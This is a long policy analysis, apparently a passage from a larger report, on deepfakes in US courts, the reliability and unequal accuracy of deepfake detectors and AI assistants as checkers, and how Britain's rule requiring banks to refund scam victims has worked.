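| Draft Rule 707 | That the AI's output is reliable, ordinarily through an expert | Nothing at first | The party offering it |

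The second step of Rule 901(c) would make the biggest difference. Today, a recording may go to the jury because a witness vouches for it, even if the challenger has produced strong evidence of forgery. Under the draft, the party offering the recording would first have to persuade the judge that it is authentic, and a witness who recognised the voice ordinarily wouldn't be enough.

A challenger might manage the first step cheaply. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Capra proposed in September 2026 to list facts that could support a challenge, including odd timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, a missing original and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. The tenant might be able to show that the phone was switched off when the voicemail was supposedly left.

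The same list could hurt someone whose evidence is real. A worker who filmed an assault, sent the clip to a friend and later broke the phone has no original file. If the employer's lawyers challenge the clip successfully, the worker may need an expert to get it admitted. A large company with managed devices and automatic backups can produce the history of its recordings much more easily.

Rule 707 would probably also apply to detectors, software that estimates whether AI made a file. Under the rule, a litigant without an expert generally couldn't just show the jury a detector's score. The accuracy of detectors is a separate problem.

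Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, got mixed responses and decided at its May 2026 meeting to study a revised version further. It also kept Rule 901(c) as a working draft in case courts need it. Experts discussed deepfakes with the committee in Boston on 15 October. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if the committee had put Rule 901(c) out for comment in May, the rule couldn't have taken effect before December 2028.

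### Are new rules needed?

The best evidence for waiting to change the rules is the Federal Judicial Center's survey. Of 931 judges who replied, 15 had seen anyone challenge a recording as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it only once. Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 55% wanted the rules changed, compared with five of the 15 who had, though that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

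The law professor Edward Cheng argues that the existing rules will cope even if fakes become common. Forgery is old, and jurors will learn to trust a recording only as far as they trust the person presenting it. Jurors also misjudge eyewitnesses, and courts generally deal with that through cross-examination and expert testimony instead of special rules. Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for many years before they adjust. Video is also especially valuable to people whom a jury might not believe on their word alone, such as a prisoner accusing a guard, and they would lose the most if jurors came to judge recordings as Cheng expects.

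The survey also can't count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge told the researchers about a Texas informant whose false audiovisual evidence led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case, and the deception was revealed in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has shown the informant used generative AI. Still, the case shows that a fake can lead to an indictment without any recorded dispute over its authenticity.

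The survey also covered only federal courts, while state courts handle most evictions, divorces and protective orders. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana gave NBC News the hypothetical example of his wife cloning his voice, making a threatening message and getting a restraining order from any courthouse. A judge deciding such a request may have only a few minutes and one side's account, and waiting for an expert could leave someone in danger. Nobody seems to know how often people use cloned voices this way.

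Neither draft specifies who should pay the expert. Delfino proposes that whoever introduces a deepfake or alleges one should pay at first. If that party shows hardship and good faith, the judge could move the cost to the other side or appoint a neutral expert at the court's expense. Charging the accuser would have suited *Huang*, where Tesla questioned the recording and could easily afford an expert. It would suit the tenant's case less well, because the landlord has the answering machine. The cheapest cost avoider is usually whoever holds the original device, so a judge could start by ordering that party to hand it over for examination. Someone would still have to pay the examiner, and Kolakowski's court had no money for that.

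## Who deepfake detectors work for

Deepfake detectors are usually much more reliable on a clear picture of a president than on a voice message that a neighbour has forwarded five times. Many are free and most answer within seconds, so they look like a cheap substitute for the examiner Kolakowski's court couldn't afford.

### How a detector reaches a score

Developers train a detector on a large collection of files already labelled real or fake, adjusting its internal settings until fakes score high and real files score low. Few build the whole detector from scratch. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe the image detector made by their company, BitMind. It runs a picture through four general-purpose image models, averages their outputs and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

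BitMind makes no final correction to match its scores to actual odds, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the picture is fake. Miyachi and Uys found that the mismatch between scores and odds grew substantially on heavily compressed files.

To turn the score into a verdict, the seller picks a cut-off, often 0.5, and calls everything above it fake. If the cut-off is badly placed, even a detector that is good at scoring fakes above real images can miss most fakes. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) tested 36 detectors and AI assistants on the same 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. Given one fake and one real image, the paid service TruthScan scored the fake higher 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.92, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1), but at the standard cut-off it caught only 28 of the 79 fakes. To find a better cut-off, a user would need a set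 of similar files known to be real or fake, which hardly anyone has.

### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar files

A detector learns any difference between the real and fake files it is trained on, including accidental differences in how researchers collected them. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Perception Gap* that the real and fake videos in some older collections differ in frame rate and compression format, so part of a score above 97% may come from recognising the format. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to detectors using shortcuts.

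A detector that relies on real traces of AI can still fail, because new generators leave different traces and social media platforms recompress uploads, which wipes out faint patterns in the pixels. Liu and colleagues found that the AUC of one research detector, WaveRep, fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 (chance) within five rounds of compression.

Retraining slows the decline. BitMind draws on a continuous competition in which some participants make new fakes and others try to detect them. An older version of its detector had an AUC of 0.842 on images from generators missing from its training, and a later version had an AUC of 0.902 on those images. Free detectors published with research papers rarely get this upkeep. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors from a US military research programme that has since ended, using real-world political deepfakes and some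 genuine items. Two of the three tended to give the genuine images higher "fake" scores than the deepfakes.

### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

Suppose one file in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of real files. Out of 10,000 files, the detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 990 of the 9,900 real files. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged files, or about 8%, are fake.

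Deepfake detectors are more useful to a fact-checker with a few doubtful clips than to a platform that scans everything, because a larger share of the fact-checker's clips are likely to be fake. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real files, 90% of its flags would be right when half the files are fake. If only 1% were fake, a platform scanning a million uploads would wrongly flag 99,000 real ones and catch 9,000 fakes.

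Reducing false alarms makes a detector's flags much more reliable. If one file in 100 were fake, and a detector caught 90% of fakes and flagged only 1% of real files, about 48% of the files it flagged would be fake. For this reason, researchers often report how many fakes a detector catches when its cut-off is set to allow 1% false alarms. No detector in the tests below comes close to 90% at that setting.

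### Tests on material people share

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. The AUC of leading free detectors was lower on this material than on earlier tests, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better than the free ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

Some of the gap came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple free image detector to 81% accuracy on this collection, against 82% for the best commercial one. A worried tenant or a small newsroom usually lacks the skills to retune a model.

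Paid services had mixed results in later tests. Lin and colleagues tried nine commercial tools on 232 political images. Reality Defender classified 93.5% correctly, but four of the tools scored below 65%, even though several companies in the market advertise 98% or 99% accuracy. Most of the images were fake, so calling every image fake would have scored 86%, and only four tools beat that. Calling every video fake would have scored 81.5%, and none of the three tools that accepted video beat that.

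In the 2026 test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the paid service Neural Defend caught 77 of the 79 fakes, missed one and gave no verdict on another. It also wrongly flagged three of the 21 real images. Reality Defender caught 66 fakes and flagged two real images. The other three paid services caught between 20 and 28 fakes and flagged no real images. Of the 24 free detectors, the best overall scorer caught 43 fakes and flagged four real images. Another caught every fake, but only because it labeled nearly every image fake.

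Deepfakes are harder to detect in video. BitMind's detector scored an AUC of 0.822 on the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* videos, beating the best earlier commercial result of 0.79. But with false alarms held to 1%, it caught only 24% of the fakes, a figure Miyachi and Uys report for their own product.

Liu and colleagues made fakes with recent video generators and mimicked the compression of WhatsApp, TikTok and four other platforms. With false alarms held to 1%, none of 18 research detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and similar sites, with the captions and filters that users add. Detectors that were 99% accurate on an older laboratory collection were 68% accurate on real-world deepfakes and 80% accurate on the researchers' full collection.

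The next table applies some of these rates to the two situations above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real files flagged | Flags that are right, 1 in 100 fake | Flags that are right, half fake | Fakes among files passed as real, half fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 8% | 90% | 10% |
| Neural Defend, images | 99% | 14% | 7% | 87% | 1% |
| Reality Defender, images | 84% | 10% | 8% | 90% | 15% |
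| BitMind, video | 24% | 1% | 20% | 96% | 43% |
| WaveRep, compressed video | 14% | 1% | 12% | 93% | 46% |

The two image rows are based on only 21 real pictures, so Neural Defend's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%. The video rows are more reliable, and they show that a flag on a doubtful clip is fairly trustworthy when the detector is on a strict setting, but the user learns almost nothing from a pass.

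### Faces, languages and phones

Most of the evidence on unequal performance comes from individual cases, many of them from WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video. In *TRIED* (2025), anlen and Wojciak describe how detectors struggled with a video of a Ghanaian politician because of his darker skin and the video's heavy compression. They also report that popular training collections consist largely of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label videos of people who aren't white as fake. A Ghanaian politician or a Black American job applicant therefore faces a higher risk of having real footage rejected.

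Language can also make detectors less accurate. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) lists audio cases in Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish where missing training data limited accuracy. Spanish is not a neglected language, so accuracy can also vary between dialects. Newer audio detectors seem to depend less on language, but experts who don't speak the language in a recording still can't tell when the software is wrong.

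Compression affects everyone, but it is worst for people who see only forwarded copies. A video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine was too low in quality for detectors to judge. An alleged WhatsApp conversation of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales reached the experts as a recording of a recording.

There is little evidence on whether detectors work worse on footage from cheap phones, and some of it suggests the opposite. Recent phones use AI to sharpen and merge shots, so detectors might mistake their photographs for fakes, which would affect owners of expensive models first. *LAION-Mobile* (Von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve research detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs. Several flagged 11% or fewer as fake when their cut-offs were set on old fakes, but between 17% and 91% when the cut-offs were set on modern ones. The photographs came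 from a pool taken largely with older iPhones, with only 0.03% from phones released since 2021, so the test is weak evidence about current phones at any price. Cheap cameras could still cause false alarms, because grain and autofocus that keeps readjusting resemble the flaws of AI video.

People who aren't famous face another disadvantage. Some tools compare a suspect clip with verified recordings of the same person, which works for a president but failed for a local journalist in Venezuela who had too little material online. Coding Rights' *Disassembling the Machine*, a Brazilian guide for the 2026 elections, notes that detection tools do poorly with people who have little online presence.

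Research follows the same pattern. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) sorted 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 71% concerned videos of public figures. Another 28.5% dealt with audio, almost all of it prerecorded, and none focused on catching a fake voice during a live scam call. The count relied on keywords and largely missed security conferences, so the true number may not be zero. Still, a detector would have been little help to Sharon Brightwell, who had no file to upload and only a few minutes to decide. Her family could have supplied recordings of her daughter, but the software would have had to compare them with a sobbing voice during a live phone call.

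### What journalists in poorer countries can get

Since 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers to forensic experts. In one case in Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors, but the results conflicted and one tool flagged the original. The force's experts had better tools and reached a firm conclusion.

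Human judgement often settles these cases. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence against protesters, but the experts saw that the detector had reacted to blurring and a red circle someone had added to mark a detail. A Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that another supposed Morales recording was genuine. Proving that a file is real takes more work than finding signs of forgery, but it matters because a third of the force's cases involve the liar's dividend or plausible deniability, according to WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026).

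The service is small. Under WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, an older sign-up form, new memberships depended on money and capacity, and applicants could expect a reply in the first quarter of 2024. Some experts decline very low-quality files, which are often the only copies a local reporter has. WITNESS's *Reality Check* announced a regional force for Brazil's October 2026 election, extending the model to a country with an established fact-checking community.

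WITNESS also published the TRIED benchmark, a checklist for judging whether a detector is useful in practice. It covers whether the tool can handle messy files, explains its results, is affordable and easy to use, treats different groups fairly, gets regular updates and fits into other verification work. One fact-checker couldn't use a voice detector because it required programming in Python. Other tools were free or cheap at first, but their prices went up once they had many users, which hurts newsrooms that have built their routine around them.

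WITNESS campaigns for better tools, and its force takes on some of the hardest files, so its cases show how detectors fail but not how often. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) describes a more systematic effort by WITNESS, Microsoft and Northwestern University. The benchmark has more than 50,000 AI-made items from a wide range of generators, and the team plans to keep adding new ones.

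### Comparing the ways to get a check

Few providers publish waiting times, so those below are rough.

| Route | Price | Wait | Who can use it | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free detector websites | Free, sometimes only at first | Seconds | Anyone online | Tools contradict each other |
| Open-source research detectors | Free software, but they need a powerful graphics chip | Hours to set up | People who can program | Often out of date |
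| University portals | Free | Seconds for automatic tools | Usually the public | No expert looks at the file |
| Paid detection services | Per file or by subscription | Seconds | Anyone who can pay | Quality varies widely, and some reject files without a clear face |
| WITNESS's force | WITNESS and its partners supply the work | Not fixed | Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers | Limited places |
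| Private forensic examiner | Up to tens of thousands of dollars | Days or weeks | Anyone who can pay | Price |

One university portal, the *Deepfakes Tracker* from Toronto Metropolitan University's Social Media Lab, offers detection tools and teaching material to journalists and the public. Most people can't use either of the two routes that include an expert's judgement, because one is too expensive and the other's membership rules exclude them. A tenant with a forged voicemail, for example, has only the automatic tools, and a paid tool isn't necessarily a good one.

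### Asking an AI assistant

Many people already have a general AI assistant on their phone, so these assistants would narrow the gap if they could check files well. Lin's and Deshmukh's tests both included assistants, though not always the same versions.

| Assistant | AUC, political images (Lin and colleagues) | AUC, difficult images (Deshmukh and colleagues) | Fakes caught, of 79 (Deshmukh and colleagues) | Real images flagged, of 21 (Deshmukh and colleagues) |
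| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.62 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude | 0.93 | 0.79 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen | 0.90 | 0.68 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0.65 | 0.70 | 41 | 1 |

Three of the four assistants did much better on the political images. Those had circulated publicly, and Lin and colleagues suggest that paid assistants benefit from searching online, where a fact-checker may already have exposed the fake. The other test included altered selfies and many tiny, heavily compressed images, which are closer to what a scammer sends. Fact-checkers won't have covered a fake photograph of one particular flat. On Lin's political videos, ChatGPT did best of the four, with an AUC of 0.85. Newer versions have since replaced these assistants and may do better.

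On the difficult images, the assistants rarely flagged a real picture but missed about half the fakes or more, so their main fault was false reassurance. Under the first section's assumptions, with a $500 loss at stake and one request in 200 fake, a check that catches 35% of fakes is worth 88 cents. Uploading a picture takes two minutes, which costs 50 cents, so the check is barely worthwhile. A 1% false-alarm rate, at $50 a mistake, would wipe out the gain.

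People also ask assistants to recommend a detector. One user quoted in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked for the most powerful tool for spotting a deepfake video or image. According to the study's checklist, a good answer names specific tools, doesn't promise that any of them is always right, and warns about uploading private files to outside companies.

People may more often paste in a suspicious text and ask if it is a scam, which neither image test covers. This should be easier in one respect, because the assistant doesn't need to work out whether AI wrote the message and only has to notice a familiar trick, such as a bank asking a customer to move money to a "safe" account. A well-written fake that copies a real delivery notice offers fewer clues, and the assistant can't check whether a parcel is due. The assistant can still tell the person to contact the company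 on a number they already have, which is good advice even when it has misjudged the message.

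## Britain's rule that banks repay scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a bank transfer. They repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule. The refund doesn't depend on whether the scammer used AI, so someone fooled by a cloned voice has the same claim as someone fooled by a clumsy email, and needn't prove that the voice was cloned. The official figures don't list AI scams separately.

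Britain first tried a voluntary code, which many large banks joined from 2019. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy study that the regulator commissioned to assess its own policies, reports that in 2023 members repaid 68% of what their customers lost to APP fraud. Other firms, excluding one with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17%.

### Which payments count

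The rule protects individuals, firms with fewer than ten staff and small charities. It covers transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments, which carries most everyday bank transfers, and CHAPS, which carries large ones such as house purchases. The money must have gone to an account the victim didn't control, and the victim must have been deceived about who would receive it or what it was for.

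| What the victim did | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Sent a deposit by bank transfer to a fake landlord | Yes |
| Sent money to a scammer's account abroad | No |
| Sent money to a cryptocurrency exchange | No |
| Moved money to their own account at another firm | Only if someone else really controlled that account |
| Sent money to a scammer who used the same bank | No |
| Paid a genuine builder who did poor work | No, this is a civil dispute |
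| Handed cash to a courier, as Sharon Brightwell did | No |

The bank must repay up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund. Under the voluntary code, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to stop scammers from opening accounts.

The standard of care requires customers to take account of clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report a scam promptly, answer reasonable requests for information, and either tell the police or let the bank do so. A bank can refuse a refund under this standard only if it shows that the customer failed to meet it through gross negligence, meaning serious carelessness. Neither the standard nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability, which might result from recent bereavement or dementia, materially affected their ability to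 protect themselves.

Victims also have to report within 13 months of the last payment, which could exclude many people who put money into fake investments. Refundee, a company that helps victims claim, told Frontier Economics that many of its investment cases took 18 months or longer to come to light, though its clients may not be typical.

### One claim, from loss to refund

Suppose a woman in Leeds gets a call on Monday from someone who sounds like her son. The caller says he will lose a flat unless he pays the deposit that day, so she sends £6,000 to an account at another payment firm. When her son rings on Tuesday, he knows nothing about it, and she reports the scam to her bank at ten o'clock.

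1. By noon, her bank must notify the receiving firm, which can freeze whatever is left.
2. Her bank looks at the payment, any warnings she saw and whether she was vulnerable. If it needs more information, it can pause the clock, but it must close the claim within 35 business days, or seven weeks.
3. If it doesn't pause the clock, it must pay her by the following Tuesday, five business days after her report. With the full excess, she gets £5,900.
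4. Her bank collects £2,950 from the receiving firm.

The victim has lost £100 and each firm has lost £2,950, less anything they recover. In the rule's first year, receiving firms repaid sending firms 16% of the value of claims.

Over the first 18 months, firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. Larger claims take longer. Frontier Economics found that in the first year, firms closed only 60% of claims by value within five days.

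The excess matters little to the woman in Leeds but a great deal to people who lose small sums.

| Loss | Refund with a £100 excess | Share repaid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £80 | £0 | 0% |
| £250 | £150 | 60% |
| £1,000 | £900 | 90% |
| £6,000 | £5,900 | 98% |
| £120,000 | £85,000 at most | 71% |

The cap on repayments affects very few people. The regulator had planned to set it at £415,000 but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect. In the first year, 108 accepted claims exceeded the cap, by £8.2 million in total, and firms chose to repay £2.9 million of that excess. More claims above the cap will probably emerge as investment scams come to light.

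### Checks the bank makes before the money leaves

A bank can make some checks at almost no cost to the customer. Confirmation of Payee, for example, compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and reports a match, a near match or no match before the customer sends the money. The largest banks introduced it first, and later extensions increased its coverage to about 99% of Faster Payments.

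The check works best against a scammer who impersonates someone the victim already means to pay. With it, the American home buyers who wired $449,000 after an email from fake lawyers would probably have learned that the account wasn't in their lawyers' name. The check does nothing against a seller who uses a real name and never sends the goods. A scammer can also explain away a mismatch, for example by claiming that the firm uses a different name for its client account.

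A five-second check is worthwhile even if it catches few fakes. At £12 an hour, it costs under 2p of the customer's time. If one request in 200 is fake and the name check exposes one fake in ten, it pays for itself on any transfer above about £33. A phone call to the payee costs £2 of the customer's time, so it has to prevent much larger losses to be worthwhile.

The EU has a similar check called Verification of Payee. Since 9 October 2025, its Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer it free on euro transfers, both instant and ordinary. Banks in EU countries outside the euro have until July 2027. If a bank fails to make the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund it. A customer who goes ahead after a mismatch warning generally can't claim this refund.

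Since 30 October 2024, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has also been able to hold an outgoing payment until the fourth business day after the order, instead of sending it by the end of the next business day. The delay gives people time to discover the deception. If Brightwell had paid by transfer, a one-day hold would have been enough, because her family discovered the deception soon after she paid.

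The bank's staff may still have to persuade the customer. Firms told Frontier Economics that "breaking the spell" can take several calls, some of them hours long, and that some victims never accept the warning. One bank took a cheaper approach by adding an indicator to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone. The bank says the indicator and new detection rules together cut reports of bank impersonation by more than 70%. Like a call back on a known number, the indicator doesn't require the customer to judge the caller's voice.

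### Why both 88% and 65% are right

The £316 million that firms repaid was 88% of the money in the claims they accepted. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and firms accepted 301,500. The 88% excludes the other 31% of claims. Firms classed some of those as civil disputes, found others outside the rule, and refused about 3% of all claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

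Frontier Economics calculated that refunds as a share of all confirmed scam payments that victims reported rose from 54% before the rule to 65% between January and September 2025. Those payments include many that the rule doesn't cover.

| Rate | What it measures | What lowers or raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | Refunds as a share of accepted claims | Leaves out rejected claims, but counts the excess and losses above the cap as unpaid |
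| 65% | Refunds as a share of confirmed scam losses over Faster Payments | Includes refused claims and, for several firms, transfers to crypto exchanges and victims' own accounts |
| 64% | Money returned as a share of all APP losses from personal accounts in 2025, from the trade body UK Finance | Uses a broader definition and a different way of dating claims |

The 88% figure applies to victims whose banks have already accepted their claims. The 65% figure is a better guide for someone who has just lost money and doesn't yet know what the bank will decide. The Payment Systems Regulator has also announced that firms repay 97% of in-scope claims, without explaining how it calculated that figure.

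The regulator compares its 88% with the 61% that UK Finance reported for 2024, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. UK Finance's own series is much less encouraging. It shows victims getting back 68% of their losses in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. Frontier Economics attributes the difference between UK Finance's figures and its own pre-rule figure to different treatment of recovered money, crypto payments, transfers within one bank and claim dates. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, though firms outside the old code clearly repay more than they did.

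All these rates also leave out victims who never ask for their money back. In a survey for the regulator in January 2025, only 24% of people knew about the policy, and 49% of recent victims hadn't tried to get a refund. Of those, 45% didn't realise they could or thought the money was gone. If victims who didn't claim had lost as much on average as those who did, refunds would cover about a third of all losses. They probably lost less, since people are more likely to report large losses, so the true share is probably between a third and 65%.

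### Whose money comes back

Neither the regulator's published data nor Frontier's evaluation gives refund rates by income, age or vulnerability, so they don't show whether the rule has narrowed the gap between people who have the means to check and people who don't.

Published refund rates for 2025 ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another. Former members of the voluntary code repaid 73% on average, up from 64%, and other firms repaid 35%, up from 16%. Some of the variation comes from inconsistent records and from some firms' customers losing more money to crypto scams, but firms also apply the rule differently.

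- **Care.** One firm outside the old code refused 28% of claims by value because the customer had been careless. Most larger firms refused fewer than 1%.
- **Civil disputes.** Five firms rejected about a fifth of claims by value as disputes with a genuine trader, while others rejected 2% or less.
- **Vulnerability.** Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claims as coming from vulnerable customers, with an average of 17%. Different customers may explain part of this, but a firm that rarely recognises vulnerability can also charge the excess more often.
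- **Excess.** Firms outside the old code applied it to 93% of claims, and former members to 53%.

The excess is the clearest reason to expect the rule to work less well for poorer people. Someone who loses £80 to a fake seller gets nothing back if the firm charges the full excess, and £80 may be a week's food. The rule covers the large losses that ruin people, which is probably the right priority, but it leaves small losses with the customers least able to afford them.

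Banks can also decide similar cases differently. A consumer group told Frontier Economics about two such cases, in which one bank paid within five days and the other refused. The regulator has promised to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

### Did losses fall?

Frontier estimates that authorised push payment (APP) losses over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. It collected monthly figures from 23 firms that the regulator could compel to answer, and based the estimate on 19 of them, which handle 95% of Faster Payments.

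There was no comparison group. The rule reached every firm at about the same time, and no other country was similar enough to stand in for a Britain without it. Frontier therefore compared the period from October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023. It treated the nine months in between as a transition, because firms started preparing once the regulator had published the final rules in December 2023. The calculation takes this form:

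monthly losses = α + β₁ × transition + β₂ × after + summer terms + error

"Transition" and "after" equal 1 in the months they describe and 0 otherwise. The summer terms allow for a peak in losses every June to September. α is the average monthly loss before the rule, and β₂ is the change after it. Frontier estimated β₂ at −£6.1 million a month, a reduction of £73 million over a year.

Other reasonable choices gave similar results. Moving the start of the transition by three months in either direction gave a fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month, and dropping the summer terms raised it to £7.7 million. These tests show that losses were lower after the refund rule took effect, but they can't show why, because the law on payment delays took effect three weeks later and name checks spread to more firms in the same period.

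Frontier's best evidence on cause comes from comparing firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. The firms with the most to lose from the new liability therefore improved most. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, since a firm hit unusually hard in 2023 was likely to have a better year next. But several firms said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had driven their spending. One firm outside the old code described a review led by its chief executive and losses about half what it had forecast.

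In its announcement, the regulator attributes the whole fall to its policy. Frontier Economics says only that the rule caused at least part of it. Frontier also argues that the effect may be larger, because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have pushed losses up. That is plausible, but Frontier has no estimate of how much losses would have risen.

### Why UK Finance reports a rise

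UK Finance, which represents the banks, reports that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. Both organisations can be right because they date losses differently. If a man pays into a fake investment in March 2024 and his bank closes the claim in September 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025. Frontier would date it to March 2024, but leave it out of the comparison because he took more than six months to report it.

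| | UK Finance | Frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of a loss | When the firm closed the claim | When the victim paid |
| Payments | All APP fraud, including from business accounts and to accounts abroad | Faster Payments between UK accounts |
| Late reports | Included | Left out after six months |
| Comparison | 2025 with 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023 |
| Result | Up 19% | Down 21% |

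Differences in scope explain little of the gap, because UK Finance's figure for domestic consumer payments over Faster Payments also rose, by 20% to £461 million. The dates explain more. Frontier used a six-month limit because it began collecting data in December 2025, when many recent victims hadn't yet noticed or reported a scam. Without the limit, the latest months would have looked better than they were. Even with it, scam payments from September 2025 had only about three months to come to light before the first firms answered, so the latest months may still look slightly too good.

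Some doubt remains even after dating is taken into account. Excluding investment scams, which take longest to surface, UK Finance's claims were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, probably because losses rebounded during 2025. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month before the rule to an average of 34,700 afterwards, but it reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began. The first-year average may therefore make the longer trend look better than it is.

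### Where the scammers went

Scammers can avoid the new controls by using payments that the rule doesn't cover. *Who Pays for Payment Fraud?* (Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, 2025), which Frontier cites, analysed 1.19 million posts on underground forums and found that discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology increased after banks introduced it.

Some British figures fit that pattern. Consumers' losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after four fairly stable years. Scam transfers between two accounts at the same firm rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, though the sums were small. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule took effect and fell slightly afterward. Thefts that customers never authorised stayed at about £700 million a year.

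Whether the rule has paid for itself depends on the transfers abroad. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting because of the policies. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If late-reported scams fell as much as the rest, the gain rises by £18 million. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million increase in losses abroad, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

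This calculation leaves out the main purpose of a refund, which is to return money that a household may need for rent. Frontier estimates that higher refund rates moved £39 million a year from firms to victims, but this transfer cancels out in a national total because the victims' gain is the firms' cost.

### Do refunds make people careless?

In theory, the rule should create strong moral hazard. If a £6,000 payment request has a 1 in 200 chance of being fake, and calling back to check catches 95% of fakes, the call is worth £28.50 to a customer who would bear the whole loss. It is worth only 48p to one who is certain to get back all but £100. A ten-minute call costs £2 of time at £12 an hour, so the second customer wouldn't make it.

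Few customers can be that confident. A customer who expects to get back the average 65% still has £2,100 at risk, so the call is worth about £10 to them. Most people had not heard of the rule in January 2025.

Frontier found no evidence that people had become less careful, but its tests could easily have missed a moderate change. First, repeat claims rose at the same pace as before the rule. Second, firms refused about 3% of claims for lack of care. Firms didn't record these refusals before October 2024, and some never refuse a claim on this ground because gross negligence is so hard to show. The low refusal rate may therefore reflect a lenient standard more than careful customers.

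Some banks expect customers to be careless mainly with small purchases. One complained that nobody will check before buying "a pair of expensive trainers" from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Payments to fake sellers rose by more than 10% after the rule began, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because scammers also started splitting payments to avoid controls on large sums. The excess was meant for small purchases like these, since a customer who loses £100 on trainers gets nothing back from a firm that applies it in full. Firms that waive it give up their main protection against careless purchases.

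Some people may also invent a scam to get a refund. Among 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 a quarter to 2,600, and their value rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. Medium and large firms outside the old code accounted for the whole increase, so it may reflect their inexperience with refunds. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false, but they say that false claims are hard to prove within the five-day deadline. Consumer groups reply that a firm with real suspicions can pause the deadline.

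The data cover only the first year or so of a rule that few people knew about. If more people learn about it, carelessness and false claims could both increase.

### Blocked payments and closed accounts

A bank that must repay scam victims has a reason to stop more payments, including genuine ones. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions and holds. One said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before."

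Scam payments are so rare that most of the payments banks hold are probably genuine. After the rule began, about 90 in every million Faster Payments were scams. If a bank's system caught half of them and wrongly stopped one genuine payment in a thousand, it would hold 45 scams and about 1,000 genuine payments in every million, or about 22 genuine payments for each scam. That ratio might be acceptable if each hold took two minutes to clear, but it would be much too high if each one delayed a wage bill or a house purchase for days.

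Nobody can tell which of these is closer to the truth, because firms gave Frontier no comparable figures on holds, false alarms or delays. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported few complaints about delays, and some customers were grateful for the interruption. But complaints are an imperfect measure, since a person whose payment arrives two days late may not complain.

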